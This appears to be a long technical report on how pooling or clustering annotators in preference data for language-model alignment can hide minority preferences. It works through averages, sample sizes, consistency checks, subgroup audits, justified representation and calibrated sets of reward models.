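The result also depends on whether you score predicted ratings or predicted choices. The compromise lines changed the predicted ratings but not which of two answers the model predicted a person would prefer, so the share of choices predicted correctly was 68.3% with or without them. A developer who wants to know whose favourite answer wins should score choices, since better predictions of ratings may only mean that the model has learned who tends to give high ratings.

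### What an average hides

Suppose a grouping suits 950 people and fails another 50:

| Held-out accuracy | Pooled | Grouped | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 people | 72% | 75% | 74% |
| The other 50 | 52% | 45% | 64% |
| Average over people | 71% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| Average over the two groups | 62% | 60% | 69% |

With grouping, the 50 score seven points lower than with pooling and 19 points lower than with individual modelling. The average over people, often called the micro average, is still higher with grouping than with pooling, and as high as with individual modelling. The average over groups, or macro average, gives the 50 as much weight as the 950, so it falls from 62% with pooling to 60% with grouping.

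A macro average shows the loss only if the 50 are scored as a separate group. If the algorithm had split everyone into two clusters of 500, with 25 of the 50 in each, both clusters would score 73.5%, and so would their average. The macro average also depends on how finely the analyst divides everyone else. Splitting the 950 into two groups would raise it from 60% to 65% without changing any predictions.

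Wu and Bodhwani argue that the choice of average should follow from the claim a developer wants to make. A micro average describes the typical judgment, a macro average weights every group equally, and the worst-off group's score reveals a failure concentrated in that group. The gap between the best and worst groups is a less reliable guide. In the film-recommendation study, one method had a small gap but lower accuracy, and a model that was 45% accurate for everyone would have no gap.

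Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, found a gap of this kind in real preference data. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, with ordinary pooled DPO on PRISM and on Community Alignment, the five-country dataset of comparisons. They then measured its preference margin on held-out comparisons,

margin = log π(chosen answer) − log π(rejected answer),

where π is the probability that the trained model gives to an answer. In both datasets, annotators from underrepresented education groups tended to have lower margins than either the micro or the macro average. Because these groups supplied few comparisons, their low margins barely affected the micro average.

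The finding is a good reason to report results by group, but it doesn't establish that pooling caused the gap. The evaluation used 425 comparisons from each dataset, so a group that supplied 2% of them would have only eight or nine. The margins may already have been lower before training. A long answer usually has a lower total probability than a short one, so unless the margin corrects for length, a group that likes long answers will tend to score badly. Subtracting each group's margin under the starting model would correct for both earlier differences and the effect of length.

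Imai and colleagues also tested their own method, which lets the strength of preferences vary between comparisons. On PRISM, with a different small model, it raised both the micro and macro margins. But margins can rise just because a model becomes more confident, so it would help to know how many more of each group's choices the model got right.

### The worst-served people, and bad luck

A developer can avoid choosing groups by plotting each person's loss and reporting the average for the worst-off 5%. But some people will be in that 5% by chance. If a model's true accuracy were 75% for everyone, and each person had 20 held-out judgments, measured accuracy for the worst 5% would still average only about 54%.

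Splitting the held-out judgments in two helps the developer tell whether people's low scores are due to chance. The developer uses the first 20 judgments to find the worst-served people and the next 20 to score them. If they were only unlucky, their accuracy returns to 75%. In the example with 950 people at 75% and 50 at 45%, about 51 people would have ten or fewer correct predictions in the first half, and 37 or 38 of them would be from the badly served group. Accuracy for all 51 would be about 53% in the second half.

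The split requires 40 held-out judgments per person, which is more than half of what the median Community Alignment annotator provided. With fewer, the developer can still establish that some people are badly served, but can't reliably identify them.

### How many people it takes

To estimate what share of a group prefers one answer, within a margin d and with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

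n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

members, where p is the true share. The worst case is p = 0.5, and for a margin of ten percentage points it gives n = 96. A random sample must be much larger to contain 96 members of a small group:

| Group's share of the population | Random sample that yields 96 members on average | Margin in a sample of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 960 | ±8 points |
| 5% | 1,920 | ±11 points |
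| 2% | 4,800 | ±18 points |
| 1% | 9,600 | ±25 points |

A sample of 4,800 people would include 96 members of the 2% group on average, but it could include fewer. A developer would need about 5,700 people for a 95% chance of getting at least 96.

Oversampling a group requires far fewer judgments if a short question can identify its members. The developer could ask 4,800 people that question and give the full task only to the 96 who qualify, plus a comparison sample. At 50 comparisons each, the 96 would supply 4,800 judgments, whereas giving the task to everyone would take 240,000. Population weights then correct the overall average. No screening question exists for people whose shared preference nobody has identified yet, so finding them requires a large random sample or a search of the data.

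Measuring a loss can take fewer people than measuring a preference, because each person serves as their own comparison. If individual losses in a group have a standard deviation of 20 points, 96 members are enough to measure the average loss to within four points, which would detect the seven-point loss in the earlier example but not a loss of two or three points.

### Why more judgments from the same people don't help much

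A developer with only ten members of a group might ask each of them for 50 judgments and count 500 observations. But judgments by one person resemble one another. If ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person and m is the number of judgments each person gives, the data are worth only

(total judgments) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The denominator is the design effect. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of chatbots that yield to false medical claims, applies it to sets of 48 items about the same medical question. For the ten people, with ρ = 0.3, the 500 judgments are worth about 32. Even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 10/0.3, or 33, so one judgment each from 96 people would say more about the group.

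Educational testing has the same trade-off. *Group-Level Inference with Micro-Assessments* (2026) calculates that a study can reach a standard error of 0.05 with about 500 people answering ten questions each, and that asking each person 100 questions lowers the number of people needed only to about 400.

One person's ratings tend to resemble each other, and ignoring this makes results look more certain than they are. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) drew simulated samples from real rating data and tested whether those samples could distinguish a good model from a slightly worse one. On DICES, a dataset of chatbot safety ratings, one comparison based on 5,000 ratings had a p-value of 0.019 when the simulation treated each item's raters as new people. The p-value rose to 0.045 when the simulation kept track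 of the same raters across items. For another measure, the same change raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100. In a collection of toxicity ratings, where the same raters judged batches of 20 comments, most measures needed two to five times as many ratings once the simulation kept each batch's raters together.

More judgments per person can't show whether other members of the group want the same thing, but they are still useful. They show what that person wants, which an individual model needs, and they leave more judgments to hold out for testing.

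### A stable minority or a noisy one?

Low accuracy for some people may mean that the model fails to capture their preferences, or that they have no firm preferences. Asking the same people again helps distinguish these cases. In the split population from the first section, 65% of the people who chose the less popular answer would choose it again, compared with 26% in a uniform population with the same overall figures.

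Repeat answers also show how accurately any model could predict people's choices. If someone picks their usual side with probability q, they give the same answer twice with probability q² + (1 − q)². In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and chose the same side in 68% of them. That gives q = 0.8, so even a perfect model could have predicted at most about 80% of their choices. Where the first preference had been slight, participants repeated it in 17 of 29 cases (59%), which lowers the limit to about 71%. Ten people are too few for a general estimate, but the calculation works for any group. A group's loss can then be judged by how far the model's accuracy falls below the group's limit, so 45% accuracy is a very small loss if the limit is 50% but a large one if it is 80%.

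Overall preferences can be stable even when individuals' preferences are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its data into random halves and found that overall preferences in the two halves nearly matched, with a reliability of about 0.97. Thousands of people with inconsistent preferences could produce the same agreement, because their inconsistencies would average out.

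Removing annotators who seem inconsistent can silence a minority. *Position* argues that much of the feedback used in RLHF does not reflect genuine preferences. It analyses PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. Annotators with above-median inconsistency gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the others, and filtering them out changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent annotators therefore differed systematically from the rest, and removing them made the overall standard stricter.

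It is much less clear whether the lenient annotators really had no firm views. The researchers measured inconsistency here by dividing the variance of a person's ratings within a harm theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings, rather than by asking anyone the same question twice. Someone who rates a question about how locks work at 5 and a request for help with a burglary at 95 has a high variance within the theme because they noticed the difference, while someone who rates everything about burglary at 90 looks consistent. Some of the 13 points may therefore reflect a difference between people who judge each prompt and people who react to its subject.

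The 18.6% also needs a comparison with random deletion. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Drawing panels from a random half of the annotators would show how many verdicts change just because the pool is smaller.

For collecting real repeats, the same paper sensibly recommends repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in another session. It suggests 15 to 20 repeats to judge one annotator's consistency. At a repetition rate of 8%, 15 repeats would take about 190 judgments, nearly three times what the median Community Alignment annotator gave. Most projects could more easily pool a group's repeats and estimate the group's consistency. But repeats can't reveal that people understood the question differently, because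 an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" can still pass a consistency test.

### Unacceptable or second best?

Overriding even a stable preference can do little harm. Suppose 900 people prefer answer A and 100 prefer B, and the system gives everyone A. If 95 of the 100 also find A acceptable, five people have a serious complaint. If only ten find it acceptable, 90 people do. A forced choice between A and B produces the same data in both cases.

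The difference can change which answer looks better. In the second case, suppose 95% of the people who prefer A would also accept B. Giving everyone B would then leave 45 people with an unacceptable answer, compared with 90 under A, even though nine people in ten prefer A.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) directly asked twenty Malaysian participants which chatbot answers they found acceptable on contested local subjects such as religion, language and labour. Three participants saw each of 107 prompts, along with three answers, and could accept as many answers as they liked. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had the support of two or more of the three participants. On those prompts, a method that kept only the most accepted answer would have discarded at least one other answer that most of the panel found acceptable.

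This figure is weaker evidence of cultural differences than it might seem. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported answers, which is almost exactly what Chua and colleagues found. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of different outlooks. On one prompt about speaking Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a practical answer, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and office habits.

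The study does show how misleading a single winner can be. The first, second and third answers had majority support on similar numbers of prompts (79, 80 and 73), but they came top on 57, 36 and 14, which makes the third look unpopular. There was a tie for first place on 44 prompts, so the tie-breaking rule may account for some of the first answer's lead.

With three participants per prompt, the study can't measure how a small minority fares. It counts an answer that only one person accepted as unsupported, and because Chua and colleagues assigned prompts at random, a question about Sabah may not have gone to anyone from Sabah. A larger project could ask members of each group the same two questions: which answer they prefer, and which they would find unacceptable. Responses to the second question would identify the losses that matter most.

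### From labels to the model's behaviour

A measured loss may have started at any of several stages, so a developer who wants to repair it should follow one group's preference through the whole process. Take the six people from the clustering example who disliked jokes about illness and ended up in a cluster with 34 people who enjoyed them. Assume that the starting model gives the answers with and without the joke equally often, and that β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from that model, is 0.1:

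| Stage | How often it favours the answer without the joke |
|---|---|
| The six people's own choices | 90% |
| All choices in their cluster | 39% |
| The cluster's reward model | 39% |
| The trained model | 1% |

The reward model fits its data perfectly, so improving it would not help. The grouping made a clearly preferred answer lose, and training then almost eliminated it. A stronger penalty would make training suppress the answer less, but it could not restore the 90%.

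With real data, the developer can change one stage at a time. Training a reward model on the six people's own choices would show whether it can represent their preference. If it can and the cluster's model can't, the grouping caused the loss. If a group's reward model predicts its held-out choices well but the trained model still gives its members answers they reject, the loss happened during training. If no candidate answer left out the joke, the loss happened before anyone made a choice, and no change to a later stage would recover it.

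Stopping the measurement at the reward model is risky because the reward model's accuracy only weakly predicts how the trained model behaves. Raj cites a 2025 study of personalised preferences by Rezk and colleagues, which found a rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31 between the two. Raj's own training experiment supports this. Correcting the reward model's scores doesn't change the order of a person's answers, yet training with the uncorrected scores broke down once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, while training with the corrected scores did not.

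The developer can first check the trained model with the margin that Imai and colleagues used, since it needs no new answers. But the margin covers only the pairs in the dataset, and the model may write something else entirely. The developer should also sample new answers from the model and check whether any that people would choose have disappeared. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which people choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The model is off by only ten percentage points, but one person in ten never gets the answer they would choose. If a model gave an answer 10% of the time, 29 samples would include it at least once with 95% probability, so its absence from 29 samples is good evidence that the model gives it less often than that.

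Finally, members of the group should judge the new answers without knowing which model wrote them. An automated judge such as GPT-4 can cheaply evaluate a whole test set, but it doesn't show whether the six people would object. If they find the grouped model's answers unacceptable more often than the pooled model's, the grouping has made the model worse for them in a way they would notice when using it.

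## How can you find a minority that the grouping never named?

A developer can measure what a grouping cost the six people who dislike jokes about illness only after discovering that they exist. No recorded attribute identifies them, and the clustering algorithm put them with 34 people who enjoy such jokes. An auditor who has the judgments, and a record of who made each one, can look for groups like this with five tests, which run from a cheap check on the grouping to an audit of the final output:

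| Test | What it takes | What it gives | Whom it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrouping | Judgments linked to people | A list of people who change groups | A minority that always stays inside one larger group |
| Adding a group or axis | Judgments held back from fitting | Whether the addition improves predictions | Groups too small to affect the average |
| Planting a minority | The whole pipeline, and time to rerun it | The smallest group the pipeline can find | Minorities unlike the planted one |
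| Subgroup search | Attributes and earlier answers | Groups whose choices the model predicts badly | Groups that no combination describes |
| Auditing the output | Votes on chosen and unchosen statements | Blocs left with nothing they approve | Groups below a size threshold |

### Who keeps changing groups?

The auditor runs the clustering many times with small changes, such as a new random seed, a random resample of each person's judgments, or one more or one fewer cluster. The number each cluster gets is arbitrary, so the auditor matches clusters between runs by the members they share, then lists the people who often end up outside their usual cluster.

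In the earlier pool, 80 majority and 20 minority annotators each judged five pairs and took their own type's side 70% of the time. An auditor can resample each person's five choices, keeping the cluster models fixed, and see who changes cluster. Someone with four minority-side choices moves to the majority's cluster in 26% of resamples, and someone with three moves to the minority's cluster in 34%. Everybody else moves less than 10% of the time. A list of people who move at least a quarter of the time would have about 26 names, 13 of them from the minority. The list is a useful lead because the minority is half of it but only a fifth of the pool, although the auditor can't yet tell which names belong to the minority.

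Changing only the seed is the weakest version of this test. Polis passes it, but Gelauff often got a different number of groups when clustering the final votes from scratch. High stability can also come from the algorithm itself. *Partitioning Israeli Municipalities into Politically Homogeneous Cantons* (2026) grouped municipalities separately for each of five elections and compared the results using the adjusted Rand index. This index measures how consistently two groupings put the same pairs together or apart, where 1 means the groupings are identical and 0 means they agree only as much as expected by chance. One method was almost perfectly stable, but only because small changes in the votes hardly affected it. Another scored between 0.42 and 0.59 on the same elections.

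Trying a second algorithm is therefore worthwhile. In *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data*, Dinkelberg, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2021) looked for two opposed camps in a survey of attitudes to science and health. Two algorithms put 98.5% of people in the same camps in Singapore, but only 54% in Cameroon. Two unrelated splits of the same sizes would agree on about 59%, so the Cameroonian camps depended entirely on the choice of algorithm.

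The number of clusters matters as much. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) clustered Spanish-language annotators by how they labelled texts for sexism. The silhouette score was highest with two clusters, but one of these included annotators who had answered "yes" for as few as 7% of texts and others who had done so for as many as 89%. Three clusters separated them much better.

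People can also change groups because they answer inconsistently or because their views lie between two clusters. Removing everyone who seems unreliable is risky, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varied continuously among the PluriHarms annotators, with no separate set of unreliable ones. A better check is whether the people on the list agree with one another on questions that weren't used in the clustering. If they agree more than people on random lists of the same size do, they may be a group.

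The list can miss a minority inside a stable cluster. The six people who dislike jokes about illness, for example, would probably never appear on it, because they share a taste for long answers with the other 34 and would stay in the same cluster in nearly every run.

### Does an extra group predict anything?

To find a minority inside a stable group, the auditor can add a cluster or an axis and see whether it helps. Explaining more of the variation in people's answers is not enough evidence that it does, because the larger model explains more even when there is no minority to find. If people's positions on a scale follow a single bell curve, splitting the curve in the middle explains 64% of the variance, although there is only one group.

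Axes have the same problem, because an extra axis will fit whatever random patterns the data contain, as happened with the shuffled Community Notes ratings. When Andreou and Sirivianos fitted three axes to the real ratings, the third hardly improved predictions of held-out ratings, even though the three looked equally important, accounting for 36%, 33% and 31% of the variation in the notes' positions.

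For a sound test of an extra cluster, the auditor fits the model with and without it and records how much it reduces the error on held-out judgments. The auditor then shuffles the data and repeats the procedure, say 99 times. If the cluster made no real difference, its reduction would exceed all 99 from the shuffled data only 1 time in 100. Andreou and Sirivianos ran a simpler version of this test, and the second axis reduced the error in each of five random splits of the ratings.

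The right shuffle depends on what the auditor is testing for. Shuffling all the ratings together also removes differences in how lenient people are and how popular items are, so almost any real pattern will stand out against the shuffled data. To test for a group hidden inside an existing cluster, the auditor can shuffle the answers to each question among that cluster's members only. This keeps the cluster's overall rate on every question but breaks the link between each person's answers. An extra cluster can then improve the fit more on the real answers than on the shuffled ones only if some members differ consistently from the rest. With yes-or-no labels, that difference may just be a habit of saying yes.

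The test's main weakness is that it uses an average. Giving the six their own cluster would cut the mean squared error of predictions for them on joke questions from 0.35 to 0.09. Across all 100 people and both kinds of question, the error would fall only from 0.191 to 0.181, and the improvement from separating a group of one or two people would be too small to distinguish from noise. The auditor should also plot how much the predictions for each person improve. If they improve a lot for a few people and not at all for everyone else, those few may be a minority that the grouping missed.

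If the extra cluster passes, the auditor still has to find out what its members have in common. Dinkelberg and colleagues shuffle the answers to one question at a time and measure how much more the members of each group then differ from one another. In a 2016 survey of American voters, shuffling the answers on welfare had almost nine times the effect of shuffling those on immigration, so the division into two groups depended much more on answers about welfare.

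### Planting a minority

*Voices in a Crowd* (2024), which clustered annotators in order to find minority perspectives, reports one minority so small that the method could not separate it from everyone else. An auditor can find out how small is too small by creating a minority of known size and checking whether the pipeline finds it. No published study seems to have done this by altering real annotators' choices, so this is a proposed design:

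1. Choose a theme, such as comparisons in which one answer contains a joke about illness.
2. Pick 5% of the annotators at random and reverse their choices on that theme, leaving all their other choices alone.
3. Run the whole pipeline on the altered data, from clustering to the trained model.
4. Record how many of the planted people end up together, how well their assigned model predicts their held-out choices, and how often the trained model gives answers they would choose.
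5. Repeat this with new random picks and with shares from 1% to 20%, and plot each result against the share.

Reversing annotators' real choices keeps their inconsistency. For example, someone who chose the answer with the joke 70% of the time now rejects it 70% of the time.

It helps to know the best result any algorithm could achieve. Suppose 1,000 annotators each judge 13 pairs on the theme and take their own side 70% of the time. Even an algorithm that knew both sides' exact rates and sizes, and misplaced as few people as possible, would get only these results:

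| Planted people | Found | Outsiders placed with them | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 13 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 33 | 4 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 83 | 16 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 167 | 15 | 0.88 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1. A real algorithm also has to discover that the group exists, so it will usually score below these figures. If its curve is close to them, the auditor needs more judgments per person. If it is far below them, a better algorithm might help.

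The auditor should score the planted group separately, because an overall score can be high even when the algorithm fails to separate that group at all. In the example with 60, 34 and six people, an algorithm that merges the six with the 34 gets a high adjusted Rand index, 0.92, but an F1 score of only 0.26 for the six. Gopinadh and colleagues reported only an overall index, 0.443, for their three simulated groups, so their result doesn't show whether the algorithm found all three equally well.

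Some simulations come close to this design. Dinkelberg and colleagues planted groups in artificial survey data and varied how far apart their opinions were, but always used two groups of 50. *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data* (2026) simulated 120 people in three clusters, varied how equal the clusters were in size, and scored the smallest one separately. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) varied the minority's share in data built from film reviews and reported separate results for the minority and the majority. None of them shows what would happen to a small group among real annotators, who are much less uniform.

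A planted minority is also neater than most real ones, since its members disagree with everyone else on exactly one theme. A pipeline that finds it might therefore still miss a real minority of the same size. Failing the test is more informative, because if the pipeline can't find a planted 5%, its failure to report a real group of that size is no evidence that none exists.

### Searching combinations of attributes and answers

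The auditor can also leave the clusters aside and search directly for people whose choices the model predicts badly. Multicalibration provides a precise standard for this. A model is calibrated if, among all the choices to which it gives a 70% probability, people make about 70%. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within every group on a long list, and *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) notes that the groups may overlap. For a group g, the error is

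error(g) = Σ_v P(f = v | g) × (E[Y | f = v, g] − v)²,

where f is the predicted probability, v runs over the values it takes, and Y is 1 if the person made the choice and 0 if not.

An auditor can group people by their earlier answers to find a minority that no demographic attribute describes. If the example is scaled up to 10,000 people, 600 dislike jokes about illness and share a cluster with 3,400 others. About 529 people in that cluster would have rejected such jokes three times out of three, including 437 of the 600. The model predicts that these 529 people will choose the next joke-free answer 39% of the time, but they choose it 80% of the time. The auditor must define the group with one set of answers and test it on another, or the gap will be partly an artefact of the selection.

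An unnamed minority is hard to find because there are so many possible groups. Four attributes with four levels each give 624 groups if the auditor can leave any attribute unspecified. Adding ten yes-or-no answers raises the number to about 37 million. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, testing 624 groups at the 5% level would produce about 31 false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A ten-point gap is then significant only in a group of at least about 390 people with one judgment each, compared with 96 if the auditor had tested that group alone.

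Searching for groups in one set of people and testing them in another loses less, because only the few groups chosen in the search need a correction. Brodkey and Tamez set aside 167 of their 1,664 simulated respondents to choose five groups, mostly ones whose preferences differed from those of the whole sample, and analysed those groups among the other 1,497. But a search sample of 167 would contain about three members of a 2% minority, so an auditor looking for small groups should set aside more people, perhaps half.

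An auditor who chooses each new group after seeing the last result needs a different safeguard. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tests the claim that a model performs acceptably on every group above a given size. The guarantee against false alarms holds however the auditor searches and whenever they stop. The test can show that the model serves some group badly without identifying the worst-served group.

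The choice of error measure can also hide small groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) notes that the measure used in the theory depends on a group's size as well as its error, so a 51-point gap for 6% of people counts about the same as a four-point gap for 80%. The paper instead divides by the group's size and reports the worst group, but very small groups can then look worst by chance. To address this, *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) weights each group's error by how clearly it stands out from noise. This weighting favours large groups while their errors are large, so the auditor should correct those errors and search again.

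A large company can afford all of this. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no hand-written list of groups and is now part of hundreds of models at Meta. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) uses multicalibration to limit the error for clusters that the algorithm has to infer from the data.

A multicalibrated model can still serve a minority badly. If no group on the list separates the minority from everyone else, the model's predictions can be right on average across both but wrong for the minority. Even if the model correctly predicts that 600 people will reject a joke, the system using it may still tell them the joke because most people like it. Detecting this second problem requires auditing the system's output.

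### Does the output include anything they approve?

Social choice theory offers a test for projects that choose a list of statements, such as principles for a chatbot, without sorting people into groups. The test, called justified representation, applies when a project chooses k statements for n people. It requires that any n/k people who all approve the same statement include at least one person who approves a chosen statement. If a project chooses 20 statements for 1,000 people, any 50 people who all approve the same statement must include someone who approves at least one of the 20.

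Requiring one represented person in 50 is stronger than it sounds because the condition applies to every possible group of 50. If 55 people share a statement, at least six of them must approve something on the list. If only five did, the other 50 would form a group with no represented member.

De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, describe the check for approval votes. For each statement left out, the auditor counts the people who approve it but approve none of the chosen ones. Suppose that 1,000 participants each approve only the statements that matter to them, and the organisers choose the 20 with the most approvals. Three of the statements left out are:

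| Statement left out | People who approve it | Of these, people who approve none of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI should explain every refusal | 210 | 30 |
| The AI should work with screen readers | 70 | 55 |
| The AI should answer in regional languages | 48 | 48 |

The list fails because of the 55 people who want support for screen readers. Its score is the largest count divided by the threshold, which is 55/50, or 1.1, and any score below 1 passes. Suppose one of the 20 chosen statements has 240 supporters, but only 12 of them approve nothing else on the list. Replacing it with the statement about screen readers would make the list pass, as long as no other omitted statement has more than 30 unrepresented supporters. The 48 people who want regional languages would still have no statement they approve on the list, because they are two short of the threshold.

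De and colleagues applied a version of this audit to 12 sessions of public deliberations, in which moderators had chosen between five and 15 of the participants' questions for a panel of experts. Six of the 12 selections failed. Three failed narrowly, with scores between 1.02 and 1.05, but one session of the 2023 Meta forum on chatbots scored 2.2, compared with an average of 1.3 for questions drawn at random. The participants had not voted on one another's questions, so De and colleagues estimated each person's preference for a question by how closely its wording matched that person's own. Two people can word a question similarly for different reasons, so the close results could easily change if participants voted.

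The audit is especially useful for checking bridging methods, which protect only the groups someone has named. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, used comments about campus protests from two Remesh sessions of about 300 participants each. For each of ten questions, they chose the eight comments with the highest max-min agreement across three political groups (left, centre and right). Five of the ten selections failed the audit, and on average 15% of participants approved none of the eight comments. The method counted these participants as members of a political group, but they must have disagreed with much of that group.

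A list can also pass too easily, because one statement that everybody approves satisfies the condition regardless of the other 19. The public constitution from Anthropic's consultation contains several principles that hardly anyone could reject, so it would probably pass even if it left out a minority's main concern. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, discuss a balanced version in which each chosen statement represents about the same number of people. A universally popular statement would then count for only 50 of the 1,000. The auditor could also ask participants which few statements matter most to them and audit those.

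Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, describe a stricter condition for larger groups. If 200 of the 1,000 people all approve the same four statements, at least one of those people should approve four of the 20 chosen. This prevents a project from treating a fifth of the participants as represented by a single statement. It doesn't protect groups of fewer than 50, who would need a longer list.

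Missing votes are the biggest practical problem. Halpern and colleagues report that each participant in the Taiwanese consultation on ride-sharing voted on about 11 of 197 comments. If Polis had shown comments at random, fewer than three in 1,000 participants would have voted on any given pair, so the auditor could hardly tell whether the people who approve one comment also approve another. Revel and colleagues used Remesh's predictions of the missing votes and counted any probability above 50% as approval. If such a model predicted a 39% chance of approval for each member of a minority, when 90% of them actually like the statement, the audit would record all of them as disapproving and find no problem. A final vote by everyone, like the one in the dialogue among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, would avoid this if it also included the strongest omitted statements.

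### People and options missing from the data

All five tests use recorded judgments, so they can't find people who never gave any. Zhang and colleagues hired all the Community Alignment annotators through a data-labelling platform. They told annotators to follow their own opinions, not a rubric, and had them write some of their own prompts, so the data can include unusual views. But it still leaves out people who would never sign up to label data, and reweighting the annotators can't show what those people would have said.

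Random selection reduces this problem without removing it. A citizens' assembly of 100 people drawn at random has a 13% chance of including nobody from a 2% minority, even if everyone invited accepts. DemocracySpot's *New publication* introduces an article by Paolo Spada and the blog's author on the limits of representativeness in such assemblies. The article proposes, among other things, combining several assemblies to address failures of inclusion. A separate assembly for a small group would give its members time to work out a position before a larger body outvotes them.

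In Gelauff's collection, at least a tenth of participants cast no more than one vote in their first session, and few came back. The auditor can compare the first votes of people who left early with those of people who stayed, though this misses anyone who left before voting. If people who disagreed with the first few statements left sooner, the final groups under-represent them. Voting may also be slightly more work for them, since Gelauff found that participants took 10% longer over a statement when they disagreed with the majority, but that difference is too small to explain many departures.

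The data also can't show support for an option that nobody offered, so it helps to let participants submit their own. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes platforms that collect ideas from participants, ask the group what it thinks of them, report the results and then invite new ideas. Someone with a rare problem can therefore raise it even if the organisers hadn't thought of it.

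But a submission can affect the result only if it reaches other people. Across Gelauff's conversations, fewer than half of the statements that participants submitted ever received a vote from anyone else. In a typical conversation the share was close to 90%, but a few very large conversations dominate the total. Participants also aren't told when a moderator rejects their statement. Rejected statements that had already received some votes drew more passes than comparable ones, but not significantly more disagreement. They may have been unclear or described problems that most voters had never met. An auditor can find out only by reading them, and so should ask for the rejected statements as well as the published ones.

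Interviews can reach people who left the platform or never joined it. The auditor can start with people the tests picked out, such as those who keep changing groups or who approve nothing on the final list, and then ask community organisations to suggest people who never took part. The auditor can ask which answers they would find unacceptable, what they wanted to say but couldn't, and, if they left, why. If half the members of a group would mention a particular problem, five interviews within the group have a 97% chance of bringing it up. If the group is 2% of the population and nobody else would mention the problem, about 345 interviews with randomly chosen people would be needed for the same chance.

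A few interviews can't show how common a problem is, and people an organisation recommends may share its outlook. The auditor can turn what interviewees say into new statements or candidate answers and ask a larger sample to judge them. That sample should include enough members of the group to measure how the group responds.

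## Which methods preserve more minority preferences, and what do they cost?

When an audit finds a minority that the grouping missed, the developer can give those people their own group, but will have to do the same for the next minority missed. Several methods avoid fixed groups or depend less on how they are drawn. A developer can keep several reward models that disagree, predict each annotator's judgments separately, give minorities a share of the statements or decisions, or personalise the system instead of giving everyone the same answer.

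### Matching the split

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training a set of reward models that disagree in the same proportions as people do. Each reward model r_j has a weight α_j, and the weights add up to one. For a prompt x with answers y₁ and y₂, the weighted share of models that prefer y₁ is

p̂(x, y₁, y₂) = Σ_j α_j × 1(r_j(x, y₁) > r_j(x, y₂)),

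where 1(…) equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. If p* is the share of people who prefer y₁, the set is perfectly calibrated when p̂ = p* for every pair of answers. Otherwise, its error is the average of (p̂ − p*)².

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer B. A single reward model that ranks A higher, as the majority does, predicts that everyone prefers A (p̂ = 1), so its error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Two models, one that ranks A higher with a weight of 0.7 and one that ranks B higher with a weight of 0.3, together give p̂ = 0.7 and have no error.

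An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict the 70% majority, but training can then exaggerate the majority's lead until the minority's answer almost disappears. With a calibrated set of reward models, the developer trains one chatbot per model, so the minority's answer survives.

The developer still has to decide which chatbot answers whom. Halpern and colleagues suggest presenting or merging all the answers, matching a chatbot to each user's stated preference, or picking one at random by weight. Picking at random gives the minority its preferred answer 30% of the time instead of almost never, but the majority gets its preferred answer only 70% of the time. Across both groups, people get the answer they prefer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 70% if everyone gets A.

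A fairly small set of reward models can come close to calibration. In the proof, k people are drawn at random and each is given a reward model. The average squared error is then at most 1/(4k), so 25 models keep it to 0.01, a typical error of ten percentage points. But squaring the error gives small groups very little weight. Leaving out a 30% minority adds 0.09 on the comparisons where it dissents, while leaving out a 5% minority adds only 0.0025.

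A set can even be perfectly calibrated and still contain no model for an actual minority. Suppose people also split 70/30 between answers C and D to another prompt. Both of these sets match both splits:

| Answers the model prefers | Weight in set 1 | Weight in set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| A and D | 0 | 0.3 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.3 |
| B and D | 0.3 | 0 |

If the same 30% of people want both B and D, set 2 has nothing for them. The method can't distinguish the two sets because, like pooling, it doesn't use annotators' identities. For the same reason, it may build a model for a minority that doesn't exist.

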